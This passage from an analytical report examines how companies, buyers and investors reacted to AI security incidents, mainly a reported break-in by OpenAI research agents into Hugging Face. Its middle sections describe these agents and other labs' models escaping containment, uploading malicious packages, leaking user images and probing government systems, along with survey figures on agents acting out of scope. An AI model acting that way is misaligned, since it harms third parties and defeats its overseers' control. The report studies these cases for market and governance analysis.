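The second incident involved Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' accounts on Salesforce, a sales management service. In August 2025, attackers stole the digital tokens that made these connections work and used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. Patrick Opet of JPMorganChase had described this danger that April.

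Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Salesforce then removed Drift from its app marketplace and disconnected Salesloft's other products. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Most customers therefore never had to decide whether to keep using Drift. Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products on September 7, less than two weeks after disconnecting them.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, went further than the two vendors required. It found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them, then removed all of Salesloft's software from its systems. It also tightened controls on suppliers that were not at fault, disconnecting every other outside service from its Salesforce account, issuing new keys and starting to replace the keys every week.

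Salesforce's role suggests that a platform can put much more pressure on an AI vendor than the vendor's customers can. Salesforce decided for all of them at once, whereas their hundreds of separate risk teams would have taken weeks to reach the same decision. Vendors that sell directly to customers, as the largest model developers often do, are less exposed to this pressure.

### OpenClaw and staff who installed it themselves

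OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, where it can read email, open files and run commands. It became popular in January 2026, and security researchers soon found serious flaws in it and hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public library.

Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao also restricted it. Massive, a small internet proxy company, warned its employees about OpenClaw before any of them had installed it. Most of these companies acted because of what the agent could do, before it had harmed them.

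Some companies quickly replaced their bans with controlled trials. The president of Valere, a software company, banned OpenClaw as soon as an employee mentioned it. About a week later, the company let its research team run it on an old computer to look for flaws and ways to fix them. Samsung, by contrast, took three years to go from a ban to a trial.

The bans put almost no commercial pressure on anyone to make OpenClaw safer, because companies had not paid for it and had no contract with its developer, Peter Steinberger, who joined OpenAI that February. They could control only their own employees.

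### Meta's break with Mercor

Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce and check training data for AI models. In March 2026, attackers broke in through LiteLLM, an open-source library for building AI tools, and took an estimated four terabytes of data. The stolen material included contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and interview recordings, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). It also included records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds parts of its training process. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach soon afterward.

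By April 4, Meta had indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor but was investigating whether the attackers had obtained its training data, Benzinga reported. Benzinga also cited a Wired report that other AI developers were reconsidering their ties to Mercor. Anthropic also investigated.

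Accounts of how the breach affected Mercor's business conflict. In July, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the breach cost Mercor its business with Meta. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by Wired and The Information, reports that Meta had not resumed work as of July 22. These accounts are consistent only if Foody wasn't counting Meta as a frontier lab.

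Mercor grew rapidly without Meta. According to 茄子, its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that develop AI models. Growth from its other customers more than made up for the loss of Meta, although Mercor had so few customers that losing one should have made it very vulnerable. In November, Mercor raised money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of October 2025, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026).

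Mercor doesn't seem to have cut prices to keep customers after its breach. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, just after the breach. Mercor could have offset discounts by paying its contractors less, but the figures show no sign of large discounts. Deloitte, by contrast, had to accept lower first-year fees from new clients after its email breach.

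Lazarus suggests the AI developers either were remarkably loyal or had nowhere else to go at that scale. Meta did have an alternative, because in June 2025 it had paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been reluctant to send sensitive training work to a company that Meta half owned. That may explain why Meta left Mercor and they apparently didn't, although the breach may also have exposed more valuable secrets from Meta than from them.

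### How the cases compare

| Case | First response | Later position | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Ban on outside chatbots | Opened three of them to DX staff in June 2026 | Ban, then managed return |
| JPMorganChase, 2023 | Curb on ChatGPT | OpenAI's models through its own gateway from 2024 | Ban, then managed return |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Companies blocked the app | Microsoft still barred its staff from the app in May 2025 but sold access to the model | Ban on the app, wider use of Chinese models |
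| Replit, 2025 | Customer complained | Customer stayed, and Replit changed the product | No withdrawal |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesforce cut the connections | Salesforce restored Salesloft's other products in September | Restriction |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Bans on work computers | Isolated tests at some companies within weeks | Ban, then restriction |
| Mercor and Meta, 2026 | Indefinite pause | Still paused in late July | Lasting suspension |
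| Mercor and OpenAI, 2026 | Investigation | Work continued | No withdrawal |

Companies banned AI products most readily when losing access would disrupt little of their work. Few relied on ChatGPT for important work in early 2023, and hardly any had built anything on DeepSeek's app or OpenClaw before blocking them. Customers that depended on a product tended to restrict its use or continue as before. This fits the earlier finding that switching costs keep customers from leaving, and it suggests that bans will become rarer as companies build more of their work around AI.

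Several of the bans are also poor evidence of how much an incident matters. JPMorganChase acted without an incident, the companies that blocked DeepSeek were mostly worried about China, and many companies banned OpenClaw before it had harmed them. Meta's suspension of Mercor is the clearest example in this section of a customer punishing a vendor for a specific security failure.

### How often incidents lead to restrictions

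These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. The broadest study of responses is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). It covers 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into 32 types in eight categories. Four categories came from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, and the researchers added the other four to cover responses missing from that list.

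The model found no reported response in 2,803 entries, and the researchers could classify 6,893 of the rest. An entry could fall into several categories. The table shows how common the new categories were, using ranges because results differed across the three databases.

| Category | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawsuits, investigations, fines | 33.5–44.6% |
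| Restrictions on the AI system | Switching off a feature, pausing use in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market responses | Compensation, removal from app stores, limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | Refusing to take corrective action | 3.3–4.4% |

The shares would be lower if they included entries with no reported response. The researchers could classify only 65 percent of entries in the OECD's monitor, which supplied most of the data, so restrictions appeared in at most 16 percent of all its entries.

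The study covers responses by anyone, including courts, regulators and vendors, so none of these figures measures how often customers leave. For example, it counts OpenAI's decision to block ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order as a restriction. The category closest to customer withdrawal, financial and market responses, also includes compensation and settlements, so the share of incidents that led buyers to stop purchasing must be well below 16 percent.

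The study can also miss pauses by organizations that use AI. CNET, a technology news site, found errors in articles it had written with AI. Its parent company paused the practice and CNET told staff it would stop, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again. Despite the pause, neither of the study's entries on CNET received a restriction label. The model classified responses using the names of the 32 types but not their definitions. In a check of 300 entries, it agreed with two human readers somewhat more closely than they agreed with each other, but the readers had no definitions either.

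Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that internal fixes, unlike lawsuits and fines, usually don't become public, so most unannounced cuts to an agent's permissions will be missing from their data too.

### Failures inside companies

Surveys can capture some of these unreported events, and suggest that companies' own AI failures are common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). In 65 percent of their organizations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29 percent reported a measurable effect. At the same time, 46 percent were expanding their use of agents across several departments.

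Companies with something to sell paid for this survey and others like it.

| Survey | Who paid, and what it sells | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security, which sells security software | 65% had seen agents exceed their scope |
| Channel Dive, 300 business decision-makers | WitnessAI, which sells AI security software | 86% had investigated an AI incident in the past year |
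| Kroll, 1,000 security decision-makers | Kroll, which sells security and risk advice | 76% had an AI security incident in two years |
| Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* | Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI | More than half of UK firms reported an agent going rogue, with effects on the business or its customers |

All four companies benefit if buyers think that AI is risky and that everyone is using it anyway. The surveys also count different things. For example, an agent that opens the wrong folder has exceeded its scope, but few security teams would call that an incident. The true rate of serious failures is probably well below these figures, but it would have to be far below them for such failures to be rare.

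WitnessAI's chief executive, Rick Caccia, told Channel Dive that this was the first time he could think of "where risk isn't slowing anybody down". The surveys don't establish that, because companies that use AI more have more opportunities for it to fail, so failures and use would rise together even if every failure made a company more cautious. If each agent had a 2 percent chance of exceeding its scope in a year, a company with five agents would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a company with 50 would have about a 64 percent chance.

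Kroll's results show that caution makes some difference. Among organizations with the least developed security practices, 89 percent had an AI incident, compared with 54 percent of those with the most developed. More careful companies may also be better at detecting incidents, which would make the real difference larger.

The EMA survey contains the best evidence that security concerns slow adoption. Companies had indefinitely paused or formally ended 30 percent of their trials of agents, and security was a major factor in 48.5 percent of those cases, or about one in seven of all trials. This is a much stronger reaction than the public record of bans suggests. It fits the earlier prediction that companies hold back on new projects more readily than they give up existing ones. The survey doesn't show whether the companies stopped after a failure of their own, after reading about someone else's,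 or because a security review found problems.

Stopping an AI agent trial doesn't always remove the security risk. EMA found that many companies left the agents' credentials and access to live systems in place after the trial ended, and 47 percent of respondents had no reliable list of the agents they were running. An adoption survey would count such a company as having pulled back, even though an attacker could still use the access it forgot to revoke.

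## Business use of AI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best test so far of how buyers react to an AI security incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident was severe, stayed in the news for months and was clearly attributable to OpenAI, and Ramp was already publishing monthly data on how many firms paid the company. More American firms were paying OpenAI in October than in July. If two small surveys are right, the clearest change was that companies became less willing to let agents act without a person's approval.

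Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. According to *Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026), the intruders were agents running on an unreleased OpenAI research model during a test of its ability to exploit software flaws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). More disclosures followed into the autumn. OpenAI's agents had also obtained unpublished information from an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, uploaded malicious packages to the code library RubyGems, posted 53 images from users to outside websites, and tried to get information from American agencies, including the Census Bureau. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that they had mistakenly given models access to the internet.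 Anthropic's and Meta's models then acted without authorization against the live systems of uninvolved companies.

The break-in had unclear implications for OpenAI's customers. The model that broke in was not for sale, and the known victims were mostly outsiders. But Kennedy describes the model as comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Many customers also had an alternative to OpenAI. In May, 52 percent of the firms that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

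### Whether firms kept buying AI

American businesses kept adopting AI after the incident. The share of firms in Ramp's data that paid for any AI product rose from 55.2 percent in August to 55.9 percent in September, and Kharazian put it at 56.8 percent in October.

The break-in may have slowed business adoption of AI. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from just over 50 percent in March to nearly 56 percent in July, or well over a point a month. In September it rose only 0.66 points. A general scare about AI would produce this kind of slowdown, but the timing doesn't fit very well. When Ramp released the July data, it had already reported that growth at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, had slowed "in recent months". By October the overall monthly gain was back to a full point, matching the average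 over the year to September. If the break-in held adoption back, it probably did so for only a couple of months, including August, when many office workers are away.

If the break-in had scared businesses away from AI, the effect should have been strongest in industries that handle sensitive data. Between August and September, adoption rose by 0.6 percentage points in finance and insurance, the same as for all businesses, but by only 0.2 points in health care. It rose by 1.9 points in construction and 1.6 in retail. The small rise in health care is consistent with a scare, while the average rise in finance is not, but one-month changes this small are weak evidence either way.

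The Census Bureau's broader survey also shows growth. Benaich gives a rate of 19.8 percent for the two weeks ending May 3, and the rate reached 24.6 percent in the last result before the Bureau reworded its question in October. Both results used the same wording, and the period between them included the break-in and most of the disclosures.

### Whose products they bought

Ramp's monthly releases can help show whether OpenAI lost customers to its rivals, but they are easy to misread because Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. The table shows the share of firms paying each vendor. The figures for May to August and October are the ones Ramp first reported, and those for September come from its late-October dashboard. Each monthly change comes from the same release as the figure beside it.

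| Month, 2026 | OpenAI | Change (points) | Anthropic | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | −0.1 | 41.0% | +2.5 |
| June | 39.5% | −0.1 | 42.4% | +1.4 |
| July | 39.7% | +0.2 | 43.5% | +1.1 |
| August | 39.8% | +0.1 | 43.8% | +0.3 |
| September | 40.6% | +1.1 | 43.8% | +0.2 |
| October | 40.6% | 0.0 | 44.8% | +1.1 |

Ramp's revisions to its figures can be larger than any plausible effect of the incident. Ramp first put OpenAI's April share at 32.3 percent. A month later, after Ramp changed its method to capture more spending by large customers, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that OpenAI's share had fallen 0.1 points to 39.5 percent in May. That implies a revised April share of 39.6 percent, more than seven points above the original figure. Later revisions were much smaller. By October, for example, Ramp had lowered its August figures for both vendors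 by 0.3 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

In Ramp's published figures, the share of firms paying OpenAI rose 0.9 percentage points between July and October, and the share paying Anthropic rose 1.3. Adding up the monthly changes, which avoids most of the problem with revisions, gives gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points. By either method, OpenAI fell another 0.4 points behind Anthropic. If the incident caused that whole difference, the effect would be about 340 of the 85,000 firms in Ramp's sample, or 1 percent of the firms paying OpenAI.

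July is a poor starting point because the news broke in the middle of the month, and some firms may have reacted before it ended. In June, the last full month before the announcement, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put OpenAI at 39.5 percent and Anthropic at 42.4 percent. From June to October, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 2.4. OpenAI's apparent shortfall relative to Anthropic is therefore 1.3 points, or about 1,100 firms, which is three times the shortfall measured from July.

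A comparison with the months before the incident reverses this result. In May and June together, Anthropic gained 3.9 points while OpenAI lost 0.2, so the gap between them was growing by about two points a month. Over the next four months, it grew by about a third of a point a month. The sensible conclusion is that other factors affected these shares more than the incident did, because assuming that the earlier trend would have continued implies that the break-in helped OpenAI's sales. The St. Louis Fed notes that OpenAI's adoption rate had leveled off after rising through most of 2025, long before news of the break-in.

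Anthropic is also a flawed comparison because it had disclosed incidents with its own models and faced criticism after telling users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson reports that Kharazian blamed the weak uptake of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, on its cost and its strict data storage requirements. In its first month on sale, Fable made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so price alone could explain most of the weak uptake. But a company might reasonably care more about a rule that affects its own files than about a break-in at another company.

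New products arrived in the same weeks. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported in early September that OpenAI had released its Astra model and that Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and cut its caching prices by 75 percent. Anthropic had also just won a case over the Defense Department's treatment of it as a supply-chain risk, which removed one reason for cautious buyers to avoid it. September was OpenAI's best month in the table, and the release of Astra is a more likely cause than anything related to security. OpenAI's share did not change in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned another model for that month but shelved it because of poor results in safety tests.

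Kennedy does not mention SpaceXAI, which Ramp previously listed as xAI, among the companies with incidents, which could make it a better comparison. Its share rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular new agent. There is little sign that its new customers had left OpenAI, because OpenAI's share did not fall that month. Many of them probably added SpaceXAI as another supplier.

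Kitson notes that many firms in Ramp's sample are technology companies, and that the sample leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses through other systems, such as American Express. Those corporations have big risk teams and long approval processes. They also tend to sign longer contracts, so one that decided in August to leave OpenAI might still have been paying in October. Ramp's data could therefore leave out the customers most likely to object, or show their objections a year late.

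In an August survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 162 larger companies named the main platform on which they build and coordinate agents. OpenAI came first with 33 percent, ahead of Google with 24 percent and Anthropic with 11 percent (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69 percent had made them their main platform, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. So OpenAI was still the most popular choice a month after the break-in. Rebuilding an agent on another platform takes much longer than cancelling a subscription, and most of the companies using OpenAI had presumably chosen it before July.

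### How much they spent

Firms might also have stayed with OpenAI but used it less, and for a few weeks in September they seemed to have done so. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending per employee at the top 1 percent of firms had fallen 9.7 percent, from $7,976 to $7,205, in August, the first full month after the break-in. These firms supply most of the model developers' business revenue. Ramp suggested summer holidays and price cuts as explanations, and warned that the figures might change.

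By late October, Ramp had revised its August figure up to $8,568, above the July figure it had earlier reported. Ramp may have raised the July figure again too, but the apparent drop from July to August was probably due to missing transactions. The drop, as it appeared in September, was therefore not good evidence that big customers were pulling back.

The next table gives the latest available figure for each month, in dollars per employee at firms that pay for AI. The May and July figures come from earlier releases and would probably be somewhat higher after revision, so the jump from July to August is partly artificial.

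| Month, 2026 | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $11.38 | $611 | $7,450 |
| July | $11.95 | $650 | $7,976 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |
| October | $16.32 | $801 | $10,200 |

Spending also understates the growth in use because AI was getting cheaper. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. At those prices, a firm that spent the same amount in both months bought about 70 percent more tokens in September.

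A price cut can reduce a company's share of spending even when its customers use it more. Ramp tracks weekly token use and spending among firms that use its token management product. OpenAI received 44.2 percent of these firms' token spending in the week ending September 25, the day it disclosed that its agents had posted users' images on outside websites. Four weeks later it received 35.1 percent, while Anthropic's share had risen from 51.3 to 60.5 percent. This doesn't show that the firms turned away from OpenAI because of the disclosure. OpenAI's share of the tokens fell only from 40.2 to 37.2 percent, while the total number of tokens rose by 37 percent. The firms were therefore using about 27 percent more of OpenAI's tokens, at an average price that Ramp estimates had fallen by 42 percent.

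The monthly data don't show a customer backlash either. Kharazian found that in October token spending grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, the opposite order from the weekly figures. Two individual weeks are a poor basis for conclusions about customer loyalty.

Some companies restricted their staff's use of the most powerful models, but apparently to save money. Businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company default because these performed nearly as well as the most powerful ones. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also identifies cheaper models as the main force holding spending down. From outside, such a policy looks much like a security restriction because both make it harder for employees to use a frontier model.

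Companies also moved AI into more exposed work. Between June and October, customer service and support rose from 0.8 percent to 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian thinks companies may be using models to run customer service chatbots. A company frightened by the summer's news would be unlikely to start by putting AI in front of its customers, although a chatbot that answers questions can do much less damage than an agent with access to live systems.

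### What they let agents do

The strongest sign of caution comes from two other VentureBeat surveys, which asked whether companies let agents change live systems without human review. In July, 75 percent of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes based on automated tests alone, or were working to allow them within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56 percent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

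The earlier cost comparison would predict this response, which payment data can't show. The August figure of 56 percent combines the 32 percent who already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk work with the 24 percent who were still building toward them. If most of the drop came from companies that were only planning to allow such changes, they postponed giving agents more freedom rather than taking any away. That would be a milder reaction, consistent with firms' tendency to hold back on new commitments before undoing old ones.

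Neither survey used a random sample. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part, so the 19-point gap between July and August may reflect differences between the groups that have nothing to do with the news. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents. If July's group was of similar size, chance would rarely produce a gap this large between two random samples.

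The one known difference between the July and August samples is that final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44 to 53 percent of respondents. In both months they were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so this shift should have raised the August figure and does not explain the drop. Among decision-makers alone, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88 to 61 percent.

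Some of the drop in permissions may come from a change in who answered the surveys. Between the same two surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for evaluating agents rose from 31 to 59 percent. Companies don't normally come close to doubling their use of a technical product in a month, so it seems more likely that the August survey happened to reach more OpenAI customers.

If even part of the rise in the use of OpenAI's tools was real, companies that had become more worried about agents were responding by using more of OpenAI's products. That would suggest the break-in put little market pressure on OpenAI. A company that builds its safety checks with a vendor's tools would also have to replace those checks if it left that vendor.

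The surveys don't show why companies became more cautious. Plumb rules out the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, because he published it on September 12. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious possible cause, especially as OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published more details in August. But some July respondents may already have heard about the break-in when they answered. Companies' own failures with AI would also be a good reason to keep a person in the loop, even without the break-in. Of the August respondents whose companies test AI before release, 61 percent said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers.

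Budgets barely reflected the change. When asked which spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 30 percent of August respondents chose human review, compared with 31 percent in July. The share choosing safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses improper requests, fell from 16 to 11 percent. That is a small drop for samples of this size, but companies seriously alarmed by misbehaving agents might have been expected to spend more on such evaluation.

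Stevens found a drop in AI use on Sundays, which is consistent with employees supervising AI more closely. But the drop is measured from the last quarter of 2025, so much of it may have come before July.

### What buyers and their advisers said

Interviews agree with the surveys, although most of the people quoted have a commercial interest. *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) quotes Anna Collard of KnowBe4 Africa, which sells security training, as saying "Nobody I speak to is cancelling agent programmes". She says boards now ask what an agent could reach if it tried, whether anyone is watching it as it works, and whether the vendor can prove its own containment works. An ordinary security certificate doesn't prove that containment works, so it would be a real change if boards insisted on proof.

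Ian van Rensburg of Check Point, a security software company, also says that adoption isn't slowing, because the business value is real. Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 reports that the headlines have brought in new business. Boards that read about the Hugging Face break-in are asking their security chiefs for AI agents that will attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

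These executives' remarks are reasonable evidence that mass cancellations weren't happening among their clients. The executives had a commercial interest in what they said, as did the security companies that paid for surveys. But a story about frightened customers would sell security products too, so they would have no obvious reason to hide cancellations from a journalist if they were seeing many. Their remarks are weak evidence of how much those clients had changed.

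Technology executives at large companies offer firmer evidence because they can describe their own decisions. Kell (2026) interviewed several of them for *AI agents are going rogue*. Alex Balazs, the chief technology officer of Intuit, which makes financial software, was somewhat reassured that most of the incidents had happened during testing. But he thought that anyone relying on the model itself to do the right thing was expecting too much of the developers. Intuit tracks every request to its AI system and records every response. It planned this when it first designed the system, so the recent incidents can't have prompted it. Jim Fowler of Lumen Technologies, a telecommunications company, argued for "secure acceleration, not slowing down", saying that criminals and other countries wouldn't slow down.

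Cisco went furthest of the companies Kell describes. Its head of operations, Thimaya Subaiya, won't authorize any agents from outside vendors. In August the company launched its own platform, MyAgent, which brings together its approved models, agents and data. About 90,000 employees can use it, and half were using it daily within two weeks. They can also build their own agents, but a central team must approve each one, and it had approved about 700.

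Subaiya said Cisco's policy was meant to avoid "agent sprawl", the spread of separate agents through different parts of the company, and Cisco would have been planning the platform for some time before it launched. The policy could still easily be listed as a ban made in response to the summer's incidents. MyAgent runs on networking and security products that Cisco sells, so it also showcases them. The policy takes business from companies that sell finished agents, but it may not take any from model developers, because employees still use outside models that Cisco has approved. JPMorganChase's gateway had a similar effect.

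Other advice was more general. In *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026), written for finance chiefs, experts urge companies to assess an agent's risks and safeguards before giving it access to critical systems. One of them, Navrina Singh, runs Credo AI, which sells AI governance products. Another, Matt Pearl, is just as concerned that agents will find ways around controls, though he works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy research organization that sells no such products. The disclosures had evidently reached the people who approve budgets, but the advice alone is not evidence that companies followed it.

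Tredger also quotes Johan Steyn, an adviser who founded the website AIforBusiness.net. Steyn objects that the AI companies acted as "investigator, judge and defendant" and decided for themselves how much to reveal. METR and Redwood Research did examine the Hugging Face case from outside, but customers who rely on a vendor to report its own failures can't react to those it doesn't report. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Buyers who signed contracts with OpenAI over the summer didn't know about many of these cases.

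### The purchase of Hugging Face and the breach in Australia

In late August, about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, Rike and Buchanan reported. Warren Olivier of Cloudera, which sells data software, told Tredger that this showed nobody was "walking away from open AI infrastructure". The notorious attack didn't make Hugging Face unsellable, but Nvidia wanted a stronger position in open models and, unlike an ordinary customer, could repair the company's security after buying it. We also don't know what Nvidia would have paid without the break-in. And since Hugging Face was the target, the deal is very weak evidence of how buyers treat the vendor responsible.

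OpenAI's agents also got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics service in June, and Kennedy notes reports of similar activity from three other government websites. The government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which also reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

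Unlike a regulator, a customer in the same position would look at its contract, where a notice deadline might have entitled it to hear from OpenAI months earlier. But the agents were not working for the Australian government when they broke into the Medicare service, so even a well-drafted contract for ChatGPT might not have covered the breach. The same was true of RubyGems and, as far as the disclosures show, of Hugging Face. These organizations were harmed as third parties, and cancelling any OpenAI subscription they had would have done little about that harm. Governments have other options, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

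## The cost of an incident to the vendor in share price, lawsuits and insurance

A vendor that keeps its customers after an incident can still face a lower share price, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. The best-known studies of data breaches and software flaws found that share prices fell by about 2 percent or less on average, and a recent reanalysis could not distinguish the effect from zero. There is less evidence on AI incidents, partly because OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, has no publicly traded shares. Lawsuits and fines can also make a vendor pay for harm to people who were never its customers.

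### How an event study works

Economists estimate the cost to shareholders with an event study. They compare a share's return around the news with the return they would have expected given what the whole market did, and call the difference the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from trading before the news. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat.

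Suppose a vendor's shares fall 3 percent on the day of an incident while the market falls 1 percent. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the shares would probably have fallen 1.2 percent anyway, so the abnormal return is −1.8 percent. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $0.9 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news can leak early and investors need time to understand it.

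The $0.9 billion is investors' estimate of everything the incident will cost the company, including lost customers, lawsuits, fines and extra security. Adding a later fine to it would count the same loss twice. The estimate includes harm to third parties only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

A single incident is weak evidence of how incidents affect share prices, because shares move for many other reasons. If the vendor's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, a fall of 1.8 percent is within normal daily variation. Over three days the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Averaging the three-day returns across 100 unrelated incidents reduces it to about 0.35 points, so an average fall of 1 percent would be unlikely to be chance.

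The choice of benchmark can also change the measured loss, as the economic consultancy Brattle explains in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). News about one AI company can move the shares of others, so an industry index may already include part of the reaction the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a vendor's shares fall 5 percent and an index of its rivals falls 3 percent on the same news. Measured against that index, with a β of 1, the vendor's loss is only 2 percent. If the rivals instead gain 1 percent because investors expect them to win customers, the same method gives a loss of 6 percent. The payment data on AI adoption have the same weakness when rivals serve as the comparison group.

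### Data breaches and software flaws

The classic study of breaches, *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004), examined 66 breaches from 1996 to 2001. It found that the breached companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of the announcement, or about $1.65 billion per breach, while the market value of companies that sold security products rose.

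Telang and Wattal (2007) studied a situation closer to an AI vendor's, because the fault was in the product the company sold. Across 147 announcements of software flaws, the maker's shares lost about 0.6 percent on average. The loss was larger when the company had no fix ready, was small, or faced more competition. Those last two findings suggest that investors thought customers might leave, which is easier when other companies sell a similar product.

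The effect on share price also depends on what the attackers take. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that shares fell by about 1.1 percent over three days when attackers obtained personal financial information, while attacks that took no such information had little effect. By that standard, the ChatGPT bug that exposed conversation titles should have worried investors very little.

Later work has made these averages less certain. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* used data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market as a whole. It adjusted for the rise in share price volatility around an incident and for the tendency of different companies' abnormal returns to move together, both of which can make a result look more certain than it is.

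The second problem can make the average much less certain. In the example of 100 incidents, the standard deviation of the average was 0.35 points because the incidents were unrelated. If the abnormal returns have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the standard deviation rises to about 1.1 points. A researcher who still estimated an average fall of 1 percent could no longer rule out chance.

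| Study | Events | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66 breaches, 1996–2001 | Two days | −2.1% |
| Telang and Wattal | 147 announcements of software flaws | Day of the announcement | −0.6% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Attacks that exposed personal financial information | Three days | −1.1% |
| *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* | Incidents, 2012–2022 | Around the report | Not significant |

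A result that isn't significant means that the average effect is too small or too variable to detect with this method, so breaches may still reduce a company's value. *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks* (Wu, 2025) did find lower abnormal returns and higher volatility after breaches between 2005 and 2018. Shares of other companies in the same industry often rose when the breach was malicious, which suggests that investors expected them to take business from the victim. But Wu also cites studies in which competitors' shares fell because investors suspected that the competitors had the same weakness.

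These short windows can't show whether the losses last. Over 60 trading days, the standard deviation of one company's total abnormal return would grow to about 15 percentage points, which would make a permanent loss of 1 percent undetectable. A share price that returns to its old level within a few months is weak evidence that investors have forgiven the company, because other good news may have raised the price.

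### Share prices after AI failures

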